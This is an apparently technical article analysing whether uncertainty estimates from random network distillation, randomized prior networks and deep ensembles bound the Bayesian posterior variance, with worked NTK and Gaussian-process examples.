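Their explanation is that random layers push different inputs apart. If each unit outputs only the sign of its input, a layer turns a correlation of c between two inputs into (2/π) arcsin c on average. A correlation of 0.9 falls to 0.14 after five layers and about 0.015 after ten. Knowing the label at one input then barely helps predict the label at the other.

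Whether the students' errors count as excess depends on which Bayesian they are compared with. A GP with the same covariance would also learn almost nothing about one input from another, so relative to the GP the error is nearly all posterior variance. But these teachers have fewer than 100,000 weights, and a Bayesian who knew that the teacher was a network of exactly this size could probably determine them from 10 million labels, given unlimited computing time. Relative to that Bayesian, the error is mostly excess. Either way, the user gets a uselessly high estimate, which is a reason not to make prior networks very deep.

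Das and colleagues also prove that learning random sign networks becomes exponentially harder with depth for a broad family of algorithms that includes gradient descent. *A Deep Conditioning Treatment of Neural Networks* (2020) strengthens this by showing that a randomly drawn network is hard to learn with constant probability, whereas the earlier proof showed only a positive probability. For networks of depth two, *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) proves hardness results that apply to all algorithms. None of these theorems predicts the training error of a particular network on a particular set of photographs. Das and colleagues' experiments also used yes-or-no labels, which contain less information than the real-valued outputs that a predictor normally copies.

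The predictor's starting weights also affect how well it can fit the prior. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained networks to reproduce one random network after another on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Given the same amount of training on each, they fitted later random networks less well than earlier ones, and the decline was largest in the smallest networks. A user who wants several pairs should therefore initialise every predictor afresh rather than reuse one that has already learned a different prior network. The driving system of Biré and colleagues is a milder case, since its predictor fits the same random network throughout and only the set of inputs grows.

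### Whose underfitting the estimate detects

Underfitting raises the copying error, but it can lower other uncertainty measures. Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, trained networks of three sizes on 5,000 points from the curve y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x. The largest had three hidden layers of 64 units, and the smallest had one. The large networks fitted the curve and disagreed strongly outside the training range, as they should. The smaller ones couldn't follow the curve everywhere. Ensembles of these, including those with the added random networks of Osband and colleagues, failed to show where within the training range the predictions were wrong. Networks that are all too small to fit the fast wiggles can agree on the same overly smooth curve.

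The copying error doesn't solve this problem, because it includes the predictor's difficulty in copying the prior network but not the prediction network's difficulty in learning the real labels. If random networks of the chosen architecture are smoother than y = x + sin 4x + sin 13x, a small predictor may copy them almost perfectly while a small prediction network misses the function's oscillations. The uncertainty estimate is then low even though the predictions are wrong. Abbas and colleagues had more success with networks that learn to output a variance with each prediction. These networks are trained on the real labels, so the variance can grow wherever the fit is poor.

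### What training leaves unlearned

Gradient descent reduces some parts of the error faster than others. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) describes how networks learn the low-frequency components of a function, its slow variations, before the high-frequency ones. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) defines this bias more generally by splitting the remaining error into the eigenfunctions of a suitable operator, which play the role of pure frequencies. Spectral bias then means that the smoother parts of the error shrink faster.

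In the equation from Zanger and colleagues, if Θ has a correlation of 0.8 between two training points, the part of the error that the points share decays like e^(−1.8t), where t is training time. The difference between their errors decays like e^(−0.2t), so it takes nine times as long to learn. If the prior network's outputs also have a correlation of 0.8 and the predictor starts at zero, the expected training loss falls from 1 to about 0.046 by t = 2. The shared part is almost gone by then, but 67% of the difference remains. Between t = 2 and t = 3 the loss drops by only 0.015, so someone watching the loss curve might well decide that training has converged.

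Larger networks of the usual kind show the same pattern. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the high-frequency part of the error often remains non-negligible after the loss levels off. It adds that the strength of the bias depends on the activation function, and that piecewise-linear functions such as the rectified linear unit weaken it because they allow kinks. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), the evidence for the explanation through Θ covers only some architectures.

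The slow parts of the error decay even more slowly when training points are close together. If the two training points have a correlation of 0.99 under Θ, the difference between their errors decays like e^(−0.01t), which is 20 times slower than before. A set of 20,000 photographs contains many more near-duplicates than a set of 75, which may partly explain the larger training error on the four-class set, although the two error figures alone can't confirm this. The shape of the data also matters, since *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* finds that high frequencies become easier to learn when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface with a complicated shape.

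Slow learning adds little excess if the prior network contains little of what the predictor learns slowly. In the two-point example, the difference between the prior network's two outputs accounts for only a tenth of the prior variance. If the outputs had a correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.8, the difference would account for 35%, and the training loss at t = 2 would be about 0.16 instead of 0.046. A smoother prior is therefore easier to copy and gives a lower uncertainty estimate on familiar inputs. It also lowers the posterior variance, so if the true function is rough, the estimate becomes too low instead of too high.

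### When it is safe to subtract σ²_A

The algorithm's last step subtracts σ²_A from the measured error, which is sound when that error contains noise of known variance. In the one-point example with noise of variance 0.25, a predictor trained on a noisy label can reach an expected error of 0.49, the posterior variance. If the user measures that error against a noisy version of the prior network's output at the test point, the expected result is 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74, and subtracting 0.25 gives 0.49 again. If the user measures it against the exact output, there is no noise to remove, and subtracting 0.25 leaves 0.24, less than half the posterior variance. The user can compute the prior network's exact output anywhere, so the simplest solution is to measure the error against that output and subtract nothing.

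The training procedure can account for known noise in the training labels instead. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues penalize how far the weights move, with a penalty strength β_N. When the loss is an average over N points, this strength corresponds to a noise variance of Nβ_N, so a variance of 0.25 requires β_N = 0.0025 with 100 points and 0.0000125 with 20,000. If the user goes from 100 to 20,000 points but leaves β_N at 0.0025, the predictor behaves as if the noise variance were 50. With a fixed β_N, the rougher parts of the prior function stay partly unlearned however much data there is, and the estimate doesn't concentrate.

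Subtracting σ²_A does not properly correct for leftover training error, because that error is not noise and does not add the same amount at every input. If training stops with a loss of 0.57, setting σ²_A = 0.57 brings the estimate down to about zero on the training data. It also makes the loss equal to σ²_A, as Proposition 2 requires, but only by definition and only for that dataset.

In the half-trained example, the expected error at an input with correlation ρ to the training point is 1 − ρ² + ρ²r². Subtracting the training error r² leaves (1 − r²)(1 − ρ²), which is the posterior variance multiplied by 1 − r². This is too low wherever the posterior variance is above zero. The numbers below are for a prior variance of 1 and a leftover error of 0.57.

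| Input | Posterior variance | Expected error | After subtracting 0.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Correlation 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Correlation 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |

With these expected values, a system that asks for help when the estimate exceeds 0.5 will ask everywhere without the subtraction, even at the training point. With the subtraction it will never ask, even at inputs about which the data give no information. The margin β v̂_σ(x*) might offset some of the subtraction, but it is zero with a single pair. Raising the threshold by 0.57 gives the same decisions as subtracting 0.57, so it is no safer. Further training is safer because it lowers the estimate at the training point towards zero but leaves it at 1.00 where the data give no information.

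## Does random network distillation inherit the guarantee?

Random network distillation (RND) measures the same copying error as the method of Ciosek and colleagues, but it uses a single pair of networks, and a game-playing agent collects the data while the predictor is still learning. The lower bound on the expected error still holds despite most of these differences. It fails for the bonus the agent receives, because the algorithm first divides the error by a number that changes over time.

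### The algorithm

In the standard setup of Burda and colleagues, the agent plays 128 copies of a game in parallel. One round of the algorithm goes as follows.

1. The agent takes 128 steps in each copy. After each step, the algorithm passes the new screen through the prior network, which RND calls the target, and through the predictor. The squared distance between their outputs is the bonus for that step.
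2. The algorithm divides the bonuses by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's returns, where a return is a discounted sum of future bonuses.
3. It trains the agent's policy to collect both the bonuses and the game's own points.
4. It trains the predictor to match the target on a random quarter of the new screens.

A full run has 30,000 rounds, so the agent sees about 490 million screens and the predictor trains on about 120 million of them.

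Before either network processes a screen, the algorithm also subtracts a running mean from each pixel, divides by a running standard deviation, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target's frozen weights can't adapt to the range of the inputs, so without this rescaling its outputs might hardly differ from one screen to the next.

Of the four causes of prediction error listed earlier, only a shortage of data and imperfect optimisation remain in RND. In Lemma 1's decomposition, a shortage of data produces the posterior variance and imperfect optimisation adds to the excess, so neither can reduce the expected error below the bound.

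Burda and colleagues consider the objection that a powerful enough optimiser might copy the target perfectly on every input, which would leave no bonus for new states. To test this, they trained a predictor on a fixed number of handwritten digits, mixing zeros with a second digit in varying proportions. The predictor's error on new images of the second digit fell as that digit's share of the training set grew, so training on zeros alone had not been enough to copy the target on the second digit.

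Proposition 1 answers the objection more generally. If the target is a draw from a GP, no optimiser can bring the expected error to zero at an input where the posterior variance is positive. The objection still partly applies to a real target network, because its outputs on 120 million screens might be enough to determine its finite number of weights. But gradient descent is unlikely to recover them.

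### What changes from the theorem's setting

| Feature of RND | Lower bound on the expected error |
|---|---|
| One pair of networks (B = 1) | Survives |
| Predictor still training | Survives at any time fixed in advance |
| Screens rescaled by running statistics | Holds for the rescaled screens |
| Data chosen using earlier errors | Holds if the Bayesian sees every target output that influenced the choice |
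| Errors divided by a running scale | Fails |

Proposition 1 holds for any number of pairs, but the safety margin is computed from the spread between pairs, which can't be measured with only one. A single pair can also give very different bonuses to two states that are equally new to the agent, because the two networks may happen to agree at one of them. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reduces this inconsistency by using several targets and a predictor that learns their mean.

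However, averaging the targets lowers the bound. The mean of N independent targets has covariance κ/N, so the expected squared distance between the predictor and that mean is only guaranteed to be at least 1/N of the posterior variance under κ. With ten targets and a posterior variance of 0.36, the bound is 0.036. Ciosek and colleagues instead average the squared errors of separate predictor-target pairs, which keeps the bound at 0.36.

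*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses the same inconsistency by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution and computing the bonus from statistics of the samples. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, though it notes that similar states may have similar distributions. If target outputs were independent across states, visiting one state would give no information about any other, so the posterior variance at every unvisited state would stay at its prior value.

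The proof of Lemma 1 allows any predictor that gets its information about the target from the training outputs, so it covers a predictor halfway through training. RND's error at a given state can rise again when training on other states changes the predictor's output there, whereas a GP's posterior variance can only fall as data accumulate. Such a rise moves the error further above the posterior variance, so the bound still holds. The stopping time has to be fixed in advance, because stopping when the error looks low selects runs whose errors are low by chance.

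Random network distillation rescales each screen using a running mean and standard deviation, so the target's output for the same screen can change even though its weights don't. For example, a pixel with brightness 200 becomes 2 if the running mean is 100 and the running standard deviation is 50, but becomes 4 if the standard deviation later falls to 25. The bound still holds if X contains the rescaled screens on which the predictor trained and x* is the rescaled test screen, because the target is a fixed function of rescaled screens.

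Clipping can remove what is new about a screen before it reaches either network. If a pixel has been almost constant, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, brightness values of 50 and 200 are both clipped to 5, so two screens that differ only in that pixel become the same input. Once the predictor has learned one of them, its error on the other is also zero. The posterior variance is zero too, so the inequality holds, but the agent gets no bonus for the second screen.

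Random network distillation normalises its bonus by dividing the squared error by the standard deviation of the returns. Multiplying the outputs of both networks by c multiplies both of these quantities by c², so the bonus doesn't change. The posterior variance is also multiplied by c², so it exceeds the bonus when c is large enough. The bonus is therefore not guaranteed to be at least the posterior variance, or even any fixed fraction of it.

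Dividing by the running scale also means that a state's bonus can change while its raw error stays the same. An unvisited state with a raw error of 1 gets a bonus of 0.1 when the scale is 10 and 0.5 when the scale has fallen to 2. This is harmless for an exploring agent, which only has to compare states. A system that requests help when uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold should instead use the raw error divided by the number of outputs M, because the RND bonus is a sum over outputs and the posterior variance is for a single output.

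### When the data depend on the target

The agent returns to places where the error was high, and the error depends on the target, so the training inputs also depend on the target. Proposition 1 assumes that they are fixed independently of it. We can still prove the inequality if the target influences the agent only through outputs that the Bayesian posterior also conditions on.

1. The algorithm computes errors only at states that the agent has visited. The agent's next choice therefore depends on the target's outputs at those states and on chance events in the game and in training, which are independent of the target.
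2. Sort the draws of the target into groups that share the whole history, meaning the visited states, the target's outputs there and the chance events. Within a group, the predictor and the agent's next state are always the same.
3. Choosing an input on the basis of known outputs reveals nothing about the unknown ones. Within a group, the target's output at x* therefore still has the usual GP posterior mean and variance for the visited states.
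4. The rest of the proof of Lemma 1 then applies within each group, so the expected error there is at least σ²_X(x*), where X contains the states that the agent actually visited.

In the one-point example, suppose the agent looks for a second state only if the target's output at the first state, a, is above 1. All draws in a group have the same a, so the agent looks for a second state in all of them or in none. In either case, until the agent reaches the test point, the target's output there has mean 0.8a and variance 0.36 within the group.

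The argument also covers the agent's next state, because the agent reaches it before the algorithm evaluates the target there. The raw bonuses the agent collects along its path are therefore, on average, at least as large as the posterior variances at the time of each visit.

The condition on the Bayesian's data matters because RND computes bonuses on all screens but trains the predictor on only some of them. Burda and colleagues began with 32 copies of the game. When they went to 128, they randomly dropped three quarters of the screens from predictor training, which kept the amount of training per round the same so that the bonuses wouldn't disappear faster. With 1,024 copies, they kept about 3%. The dropped screens still affect the policy, so the Bayesian's dataset has to include them.

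If we leave them out, the inequality can fail. Suppose the target's output b at some state is a standard Gaussian, independent of all other outputs, and the predictor outputs zero there. The agent visits the state once, and the algorithm drops that screen from the predictor's training. If b² is above 1, the agent returns for the bonus and the predictor eventually learns b; otherwise the agent never returns.

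In the runs where the predictor never trains on the state, the average squared error there is about 0.29, while the posterior variance computed from the predictor's training inputs alone is 1. Over all runs, the expected error is about 0.20, still below the average posterior variance of about 0.68. A Bayesian who saw every visited screen would know b and have a variance of zero, so the correct bound holds but only guarantees that the expected error at this state is at least zero.

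### The neural tangent kernel

Proposition 1 gives a lower bound on the expected error. Zanger and colleagues derive the full distribution of the error for infinitely wide networks. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), Θ, which describes how training at one input changes a network's output at another.

The gradient at an input x lists the rate at which the network's output at x changes with each weight. Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the gradients at x and x′, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is large if weight changes that raise the output at x also raise it at x′.

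If the network has an error e at x′, a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes each weight by −ηe times the corresponding entry of the gradient at x′. This changes the output at x by about −ηeΘ(x, x′). Suppose Θ is 2 between the training point and itself, and 1.7 between the training point and the test point. Any correction at the training point is then multiplied by 1.7/2 = 0.85 at the test point, so a step that raises the output at the training point by 0.1 raises it at the test point by 0.085.

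In an ordinary network, Θ depends on the random initial weights and changes during training. In a very wide network it is a sum over so many weights that the randomness averages out. Each weight also has to move less to produce the same change in the output, so the gradients stay almost constant. In the infinite-width limit, Θ is the same for every initialisation and doesn't change during training. We can then solve for the fully trained predictor:

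h(x*) = h₀(x*) + A [f(X) − h₀(X)], with A = Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Here f is the target and h₀ is the predictor before training. The trained predictor equals h₀ plus the corrections at the training inputs, weighted by the regression coefficients in A. In the example, A is 0.85.

The NNGP kernel κ instead describes how a network's outputs vary together across random initialisations. In the example, κ gives a correlation of 0.8, so the posterior mean multiplies the training output by 0.8, whereas gradient descent multiplies the correction by 0.85.

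### The error after training

Write e₀ = h₀ − f for the error before training. Subtracting f(x*) from the equation above gives

h(x*) − f(x*) = e₀(x*) − A e₀(X).

Suppose the target's outputs are 1 at the training point and 0.9 at the test point, and the predictor's initial outputs are −0.5 and 0.2. Training raises the predictor's output by 1.5 at the training point, to match the target, and by 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275 at the test point, from 0.2 to 1.475. The final error at the test point is 0.575, or about 0.33 when squared.

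If the two networks have the same architecture and independent random weights, f and h₀ are independent Gaussian functions with covariance κ. Their difference e₀ has covariance 2κ. The final error is therefore Gaussian, with mean zero and variance 2V, where

V = κ(x*, x*) − 2A κ(X, x*) + A κ(X, X) Aᵀ.

In the example, V = 1 − 2 × 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.85² = 0.3625, so the expected RND error is 0.725. This exceeds the posterior variance under κ, which is 0.36, by 0.365. The excess has two sources.

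| Part of the expected error | Size |
|---|---|
| Posterior variance under κ | 0.36 |
| Mismatch between kernels, (0.85 − 0.8)² | 0.0025 |
| Remainder of the predictor's initial function | 0.3625 |
| Expected RND error | 0.725 |

Nearly all of the excess comes from the predictor's random initialisation. The kernel mismatch also slightly increases the remainder, which would be 0.36 if A were 0.8.

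### Twice the variance of an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same labels y from different random initialisations. A member that starts as the function g₀ ends at

g(x*) = g₀(x*) − A g₀(X) + A y.

The last term is the same for every member, so it doesn't affect the variance across members. The rest has variance V. The expected RND error is 2V, twice the ensemble variance, because the RND error contains two independent random functions, while an ensemble member contains one.

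Zanger and colleagues omit the factor of two in Corollary 3.2 of their February 2026 preprint, which equates the expected RND error with the ensemble variance. They do divide by two in the proof sketch and in their theorem for networks with several outputs, so the slip affects only the corollary's statement. In the abstract of the published version, they call the two quantities equivalent, which is true up to the factor of two.

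Subtracting one ensemble member from another also explains the factor. The labels cancel, leaving an expression with the same form as the RND error, but with the difference between the members' initial functions in place of e₀. An RND error therefore has the same distribution as the difference between two ensemble members. Because the members are independent, the variance of that difference is the sum of their variances.

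To compare RND with an ensemble on the same scale, the RND error has to be halved. In the example, halving gives 0.3625, which is only 0.0025 above the posterior variance, so almost all of the accidental safety margin is lost. With ten independent outputs, the raw estimate falls below the posterior variance in about 11% of draws, and the halved estimate does so in about 55%.

Halving is also wrong if the predictor's initial function has a different distribution from the target's. If the predictor initially outputs zero everywhere, initialisation adds nothing to the error, so the expected error already equals the posterior variance V. Halving it would give about 0.18, which is half of V. The factor isn't exactly two in the setup of Ciosek and colleagues either, because the predictor's extra layers give its initial function a different covariance from the target's.

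### Why M outputs match M + 1 networks

In the infinite-width limit, the M outputs of an RND pair have independent errors, each with variance 2V. Half their mean square is then distributed as V/M times a chi-squared variable with M degrees of freedom. Zanger and colleagues show that the sample variance of an ensemble with M + 1 members has the same distribution.

The ensemble needs one more member because its mean is unknown, and estimating it from the members' predictions uses up one degree of freedom. RND's errors have a known mean of zero, so each of the M errors contributes a degree of freedom. A single RND output therefore corresponds to an ensemble of two. The sample variance of two predictions is half their squared difference, just as the RND estimate is half the squared error.

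One predictor with 512 outputs can therefore replace an ensemble of 513 separately trained networks, if the networks are wide enough for the theory to apply. The two methods' estimates have the same distribution but can still differ at a particular input. With ten outputs, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 45% of V, and independently drawn ensemble and RND estimates would differ by more than a factor of two at about 29% of inputs.

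Zanger and colleagues tested this match in the experiment with 512 outputs described earlier. They trained the ensemble on labels from a toy function (the sum of the three coordinates minus twice their product). The two measures agreed more closely as the networks became wider.

The ensemble learned the toy labels and the RND predictor never saw them, so the agreement also supports the claim that labels have little effect on the disagreement between wide networks. But the experiment compares RND with ensembles, not with the posterior variance under κ, so it doesn't directly test the lower bound. The setting is also very different from games, since the toy inputs have three dimensions and the screens that Burda and colleagues' networks process have 7,056 (84 by 84 pixels).

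### Bayesian RND

Zanger and colleagues also change the target so that the expected error equals a posterior variance exactly. The error after training depends on the covariance of the initial error e₀, which is 2κ in standard RND. If that covariance were Θ, the variance of the final error would simplify to

Θ(x*, x*) − Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Θ(X, x*),

which is the noise-free posterior variance of a GP with kernel Θ.

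The predictor's initial function contributes κ to the initial error, so the target has to contribute Θ − κ. A network's output is a weighted sum of the activations in its last hidden layer, so its gradient with respect to the last layer's weights consists of those activations, and their inner product gives κ. The rest of Θ, which is Θ − κ, comes from the weights of all the earlier layers.

The method builds the target from the predictor's initial gradients and a separate set of random numbers. To get the covariance Θ − κ, it uses only the gradients for the earlier layers' weights and draws the random numbers from a standard Gaussian.

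The one-point example gives the following values, with Θ equal to 2 at the test point as well.

| Random function | Variance at each point | Covariance between points |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor before training (κ) | 1 | 0.8 |
| Altered target (Θ − κ) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Initial error (Θ) | 2 | 1.7 |

The expected error after training is 2 − 1.7²/2 = 0.555, which is the posterior variance under Θ. It is larger than 0.36 mainly because Θ has a larger prior variance than κ, so the difference doesn't show that the method is more conservative. If we rescaled Θ to a prior variance of 1, its posterior variance would be about 0.28.

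Proposition 1 also applies to the altered target, with Θ − κ as the prior. The posterior variance under that prior is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and the expected error exceeds it by 0.365, as in standard RND. The posterior variance under kernel Θ already includes this 0.365, so the expected error equals that variance and leaves no margin to offset sampling error. A system that relies on Bayesian RND to decide when to ask for help therefore needs an added margin, such as the chi-squared factor.

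The exact match also makes Bayesian RND useful for sampling from the posterior. Each signed error, as a function of the input, is a random draw from the posterior minus the posterior mean. Adding it to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a function that might be true, given the data. A pair of networks with M outputs provides up to M such functions without training a new network for each.

### Finite networks and changing data

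Zanger and colleagues state three main limits on their results. The networks are infinitely wide, so their hidden layers don't learn new features. Training follows full-batch gradient flow, which uses the whole dataset at every moment and takes infinitely small steps. The dataset is fixed, whereas an exploring agent keeps collecting new screens. Their analysis also covers only fully connected networks, while Burda and colleagues used convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position on the screen.

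The lower bound doesn't depend on how the predictor is trained, but the formula 2V does, and it can be very inaccurate when the data change over time.

In the one-point example, the predictor first learns the training point, which leaves an expected squared error of 0 there and 0.725 at the test point. The agent then moves to the test point, and the predictor trains only on that. This reduces the error e at the test point to zero, but it also shifts the prediction at the first point by 0.85 times the correction, so the error there becomes −0.85e. Its expected square is 0.85² × 0.725, or about 0.52. Training on both points together would have reduced the error to zero at both.

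The bonus now draws the agent back to a state where a Bayesian would have no uncertainty left. Burda and colleagues saw similar behavior in agents that had collected all the rewards they could reliably get. These agents often kept returning to dangerous objects, for instance by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. Forgetting between visits could have the same effect, though Burda and colleagues didn't test for it.

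## Does the guarantee extend to ensembles?

Members of a deep ensemble learn the real labels rather than copying a frozen network, so Proposition 1 doesn't apply to the ensemble directly. At infinite width, however, the variance across members equals the expected error of a particular predictor on a function drawn from the NNGP prior. By the Bayes-risk argument, that error is at least the posterior variance under κ.

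### The lower bound at infinite width

As shown earlier, a fully trained member that starts as the random function g₀ ends at

g(x*) = A y + [g₀(x*) − A g₀(X)], with A = Θ(x*, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹.

Only the bracket varies between members, and it is the error from using A g₀(X) to predict g₀(x*). A contains the regression coefficients for the NTK, Θ, but g₀ is drawn from the prior with kernel κ. The ensemble variance is therefore the posterior variance under κ plus the extra mean squared error from using coefficients for Θ instead of κ. In the one-point example, the best coefficient is 0.8 and gradient descent uses 0.85, so the ensemble variance is 0.36 + 0.05² = 0.3625.

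Stopping the training early changes the coefficients but not the argument. Halfway through, the coefficient is 0.425 and the variance is about 0.50. The variance also doesn't depend on the labels, so an infinitely wide ensemble trained only on zeros still has a variance of 0.3625 at the test point. If the members of a real ensemble trained on zeros agree everywhere, as Osband and colleagues feared, the cause must be something outside this theory.

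### A Bayesian with a larger variance

*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) compares the ensemble with the Bayesian posterior under a different prior, which has kernel Θ. This posterior's mean is A y, the same as the ensemble's average prediction, but its variance is at least as large as the ensemble's. The paper proves the variance inequality by manipulating matrices, but it also follows from adding two independent random functions.

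1. Both κ and Θ − κ are valid covariance functions. A draw from the prior with kernel Θ is therefore the sum of g₀, with kernel κ, and an independent function δ, with kernel Θ − κ.
2. The coefficients A are the best ones for Θ. The posterior variance under Θ is therefore the expected squared error of the rule A on the sum g₀ + δ.
3. That error is the sum of g₀(x*) − A g₀(X) and δ(x*) − A δ(X). These are independent and have mean zero, so their expected squares add up. The expected square of the g₀ term is the ensemble variance, and that of the δ term can't be negative.

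In the example, where δ has variance 1 and covariance 0.9, δ contributes 1 − 2 × 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.85² = 0.1925. Adding this to the ensemble's variance of 0.3625 gives 0.555, the variance under Θ. Both are above the variance under κ, which is 0.36. The same ordering holds for any weighted sum of predictions, such as the total over several test inputs.

He and colleagues also turn the proof into a method by adding a fixed function δ to each member, a construction that Bayesian RND later adopted for its target. At infinite width, each trained member is then an exact sample from the posterior under Θ. Training only the last layer of an ordinary network instead reduces the tangent kernel to κ, and the ensemble variance drops to 0.36.

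Noise in the labels can break the lower bound. If every member fits the same noisy labels exactly, the noise increases the Bayesian posterior variance but not the disagreement between members. To correct this, He and colleagues give each member its own copy of the labels with independent noise added, and penalise movement away from that member's initial weights. The table gives the variances at the test point in the one-point example.

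| | Exact label | Noise of variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior under κ | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Ensemble, same labels for all members | 0.3625 | 0.3625 |
| Ensemble, separate noise and a penalty for each member | 0.3625 | 0.50 |
| Posterior under Θ | 0.555 | 0.72 |

With noisy labels, the standard ensemble is therefore overconfident even compared with the narrower of the two posteriors. This is clearest at the training point, where all members make the same prediction but the posterior variance under κ is 0.2.

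### Conservative compared with which posterior?

Whether an ensemble is conservative depends on which posterior it is compared with. With exact labels, the same ensemble is conservative relative to the posterior under κ but overconfident relative to the posterior under Θ.

Two priors can give the same posterior mean but different posterior variances, so choosing a prior whose posterior mean matches the ensemble's doesn't determine whether the ensemble is overconfident. With kernel Θ, the posterior variance is 0.555, and the ensemble is overconfident by comparison because its variance is only 0.3625. With kernel Θ/2, the posterior mean is still 0.85 times the label, but the posterior variance is half as large, about 0.28, which is below the ensemble's.

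The scale of Θ also depends on the architecture. In a network of rectified linear units without biases, with weights scaled to keep the output variance constant from layer to layer, κ(x, x) doesn't change with depth. Θ(x, x) is κ(x, x) multiplied by the number of layers of weights, because each layer contributes equally. With ten layers, the prior variance under Θ is ten times the variance of the ensemble before training. A user who adds layers to improve the predictions would therefore also make the Bayesian prior much wider, perhaps without intending to.

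In their classification experiments, He et al. tune the prior's scale relative to the labels by multiplying the labels by a constant. They found that changing this constant can improve performance on familiar data at the expense of performance on unfamiliar data, or the reverse. They also say that nobody can tell in general when the larger variance will help, because every model used in practice is misspecified.

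Their results fit that caution. In one experiment, they trained ensembles on 700,000 flight records from the start of 2008 and tested them on later flights. Their method did slightly worse than standard ensembles on flights close in time to the training data, but better as the data shifted. In another, they tested networks trained on handwritten digits on both digits and other images. Among predictions made with more than 60% confidence, the new method's error rate was over 15% lower than that of the other ensembles, but it made about 0.2% more errors on the digits themselves. The method had no clear advantage when the networks were trained on colour photographs and the unfamiliar images were of house numbers.

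### When all the members agree

Ciosek and colleagues consider deep ensembles prone to overconfidence. Yang, Kissas and Perdikaris (2022), in *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks Using Randomized Priors*, repeat their example of an ensemble whose networks are convex in their weights. All members converge to the same weights, so the ensemble's uncertainty is zero.

This need not contradict the lower bound, because convexity alone doesn't make the members agree. They are only certain to agree everywhere if the training loss has a single minimum. Infinitely wide networks also have a convex squared error, because their outputs are linear in their weights during training. But a wide network has far more weights than training points, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent from different starting weights reaches different settings.

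In the earlier example of straight lines, f(x) = wx + c, κ and Θ are the same, so the ensemble's variance should exactly match the Bayesian posterior variance. The table gives both variances at x = 10.

| Training data and method | Ensemble variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact label at 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Exact label at 0, with weight decay | 0 | 100 |
| Exact labels at 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
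| Labels at 0 and 1 with noise of variance 0.25 | 0 | 28 |

With one label, gradient descent corrects c and leaves every member's slope w at its random initial value. Adding weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, pushes all the slopes to zero, so the members converge to the same flat line, which the data don't support. With two exact labels the members also converge to the same line, but the Bayesian is just as certain. So the convex example shows overconfidence only if there is weight decay or label noise, or if the comparison is with a Bayesian whose prior doesn't assume a straight line.

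Under weight decay, fitting a prior function is safer than training an ensemble. The predictor also outputs a nearly flat line, but the prior function it should copy keeps its random slope, so the expected error at x = 10 is at least 100. Label noise affects both methods, and the user accounts for it by adding noise to the prior function's outputs, as He and colleagues do with each ensemble member's labels.

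### Adding a fixed random function to each member

Osband and colleagues' ensembles combine the two approaches. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network f and a trained network h, so the targets for h are y − f(X).

Suppose that h is linear in its targets, which means that its output at x* is A[y − f(X)] + r, where r is a random remainder from its own initialisation. The member's prediction is then

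A y + [f(x*) − A f(X)] + r.

If the same network were trained to fit f instead, its error would be f(x*) − A f(X) − r. The label term A y is the same for every member, and the sign of r doesn't affect the variance, so the variance across members equals the expected error from fitting the prior. Proposition 1 therefore applies to both. For infinitely wide networks in the one-point example, both quantities equal 0.725, because f and the initial function of h each contribute 0.3625.

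The equality fails when h isn't linear in its targets. Suppose h outputs 0.8 times its target when the target is positive and zero otherwise. The expected error from copying f is then 0.36 + 0.32 = 0.68, but the ensemble variance depends on the label. For a very large positive label, h behaves linearly for almost every member, so the variance is close to 0.36. For a very large negative label, h outputs zero for almost every member, so the variance is close to 1.

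Proposition 1 doesn't cover the ensemble in this case, because it bounds an error against a known function, not the variance of predictions fitted to real labels. But the grouping argument from the proof of Lemma 1 still gives a lower bound. If we group the members by f(X) and by the random choices made in training, h(x*) is the same for every member of a group, because training uses f only through y − f(X). Members of a group therefore differ only in f(x*), whose variance within the group is σ²_X(x*) if f is drawn from a GP. Differences between groups can only add to the total variance. So the variance across members is at least the noise-free posterior variance, for any labels and any way of training h that depends on f only through f(X).

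The guarantee doesn't extend to a standard deep ensemble at finite width. Training alters the initial function g₀, and the change at x* depends on all the initial weights, not only on g₀(X). The change can therefore cancel some of the variation in g₀(x*) that the training data don't determine. This can't happen at infinite width, because the change at x* then depends on the initial weights only through g₀(X).

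### Learning operators

Yang and colleagues use fixed random networks to estimate uncertainty in operator learning, where a network learns to map one function to another, such as a fluid's initial state to its later motion. They cite the 2020 paper as showing that the uncertainty from randomised prior networks is conservative, but that paper's theorem is about the error from copying a prior function. The grouping argument extends the result to ensembles whose members have the form f + h, but their members don't have that form.

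Their networks have two parts. A branch network processes the input function u, and a trunk network processes the location y at which the user wants the output. Each produces n numbers, and the prediction is the sum of their products. A fixed random network is added to each part before the multiplication:

F(u)(y) = Σ_i [b_i(u) + βB_i(u)] [t_i(y) + βT_i(y)].

Here b and t are trainable, B and T are fixed, and β sets the strength of the fixed networks. Multiplying out the brackets gives products of fixed and trained networks, so the prediction isn't a trained function plus a fixed one.

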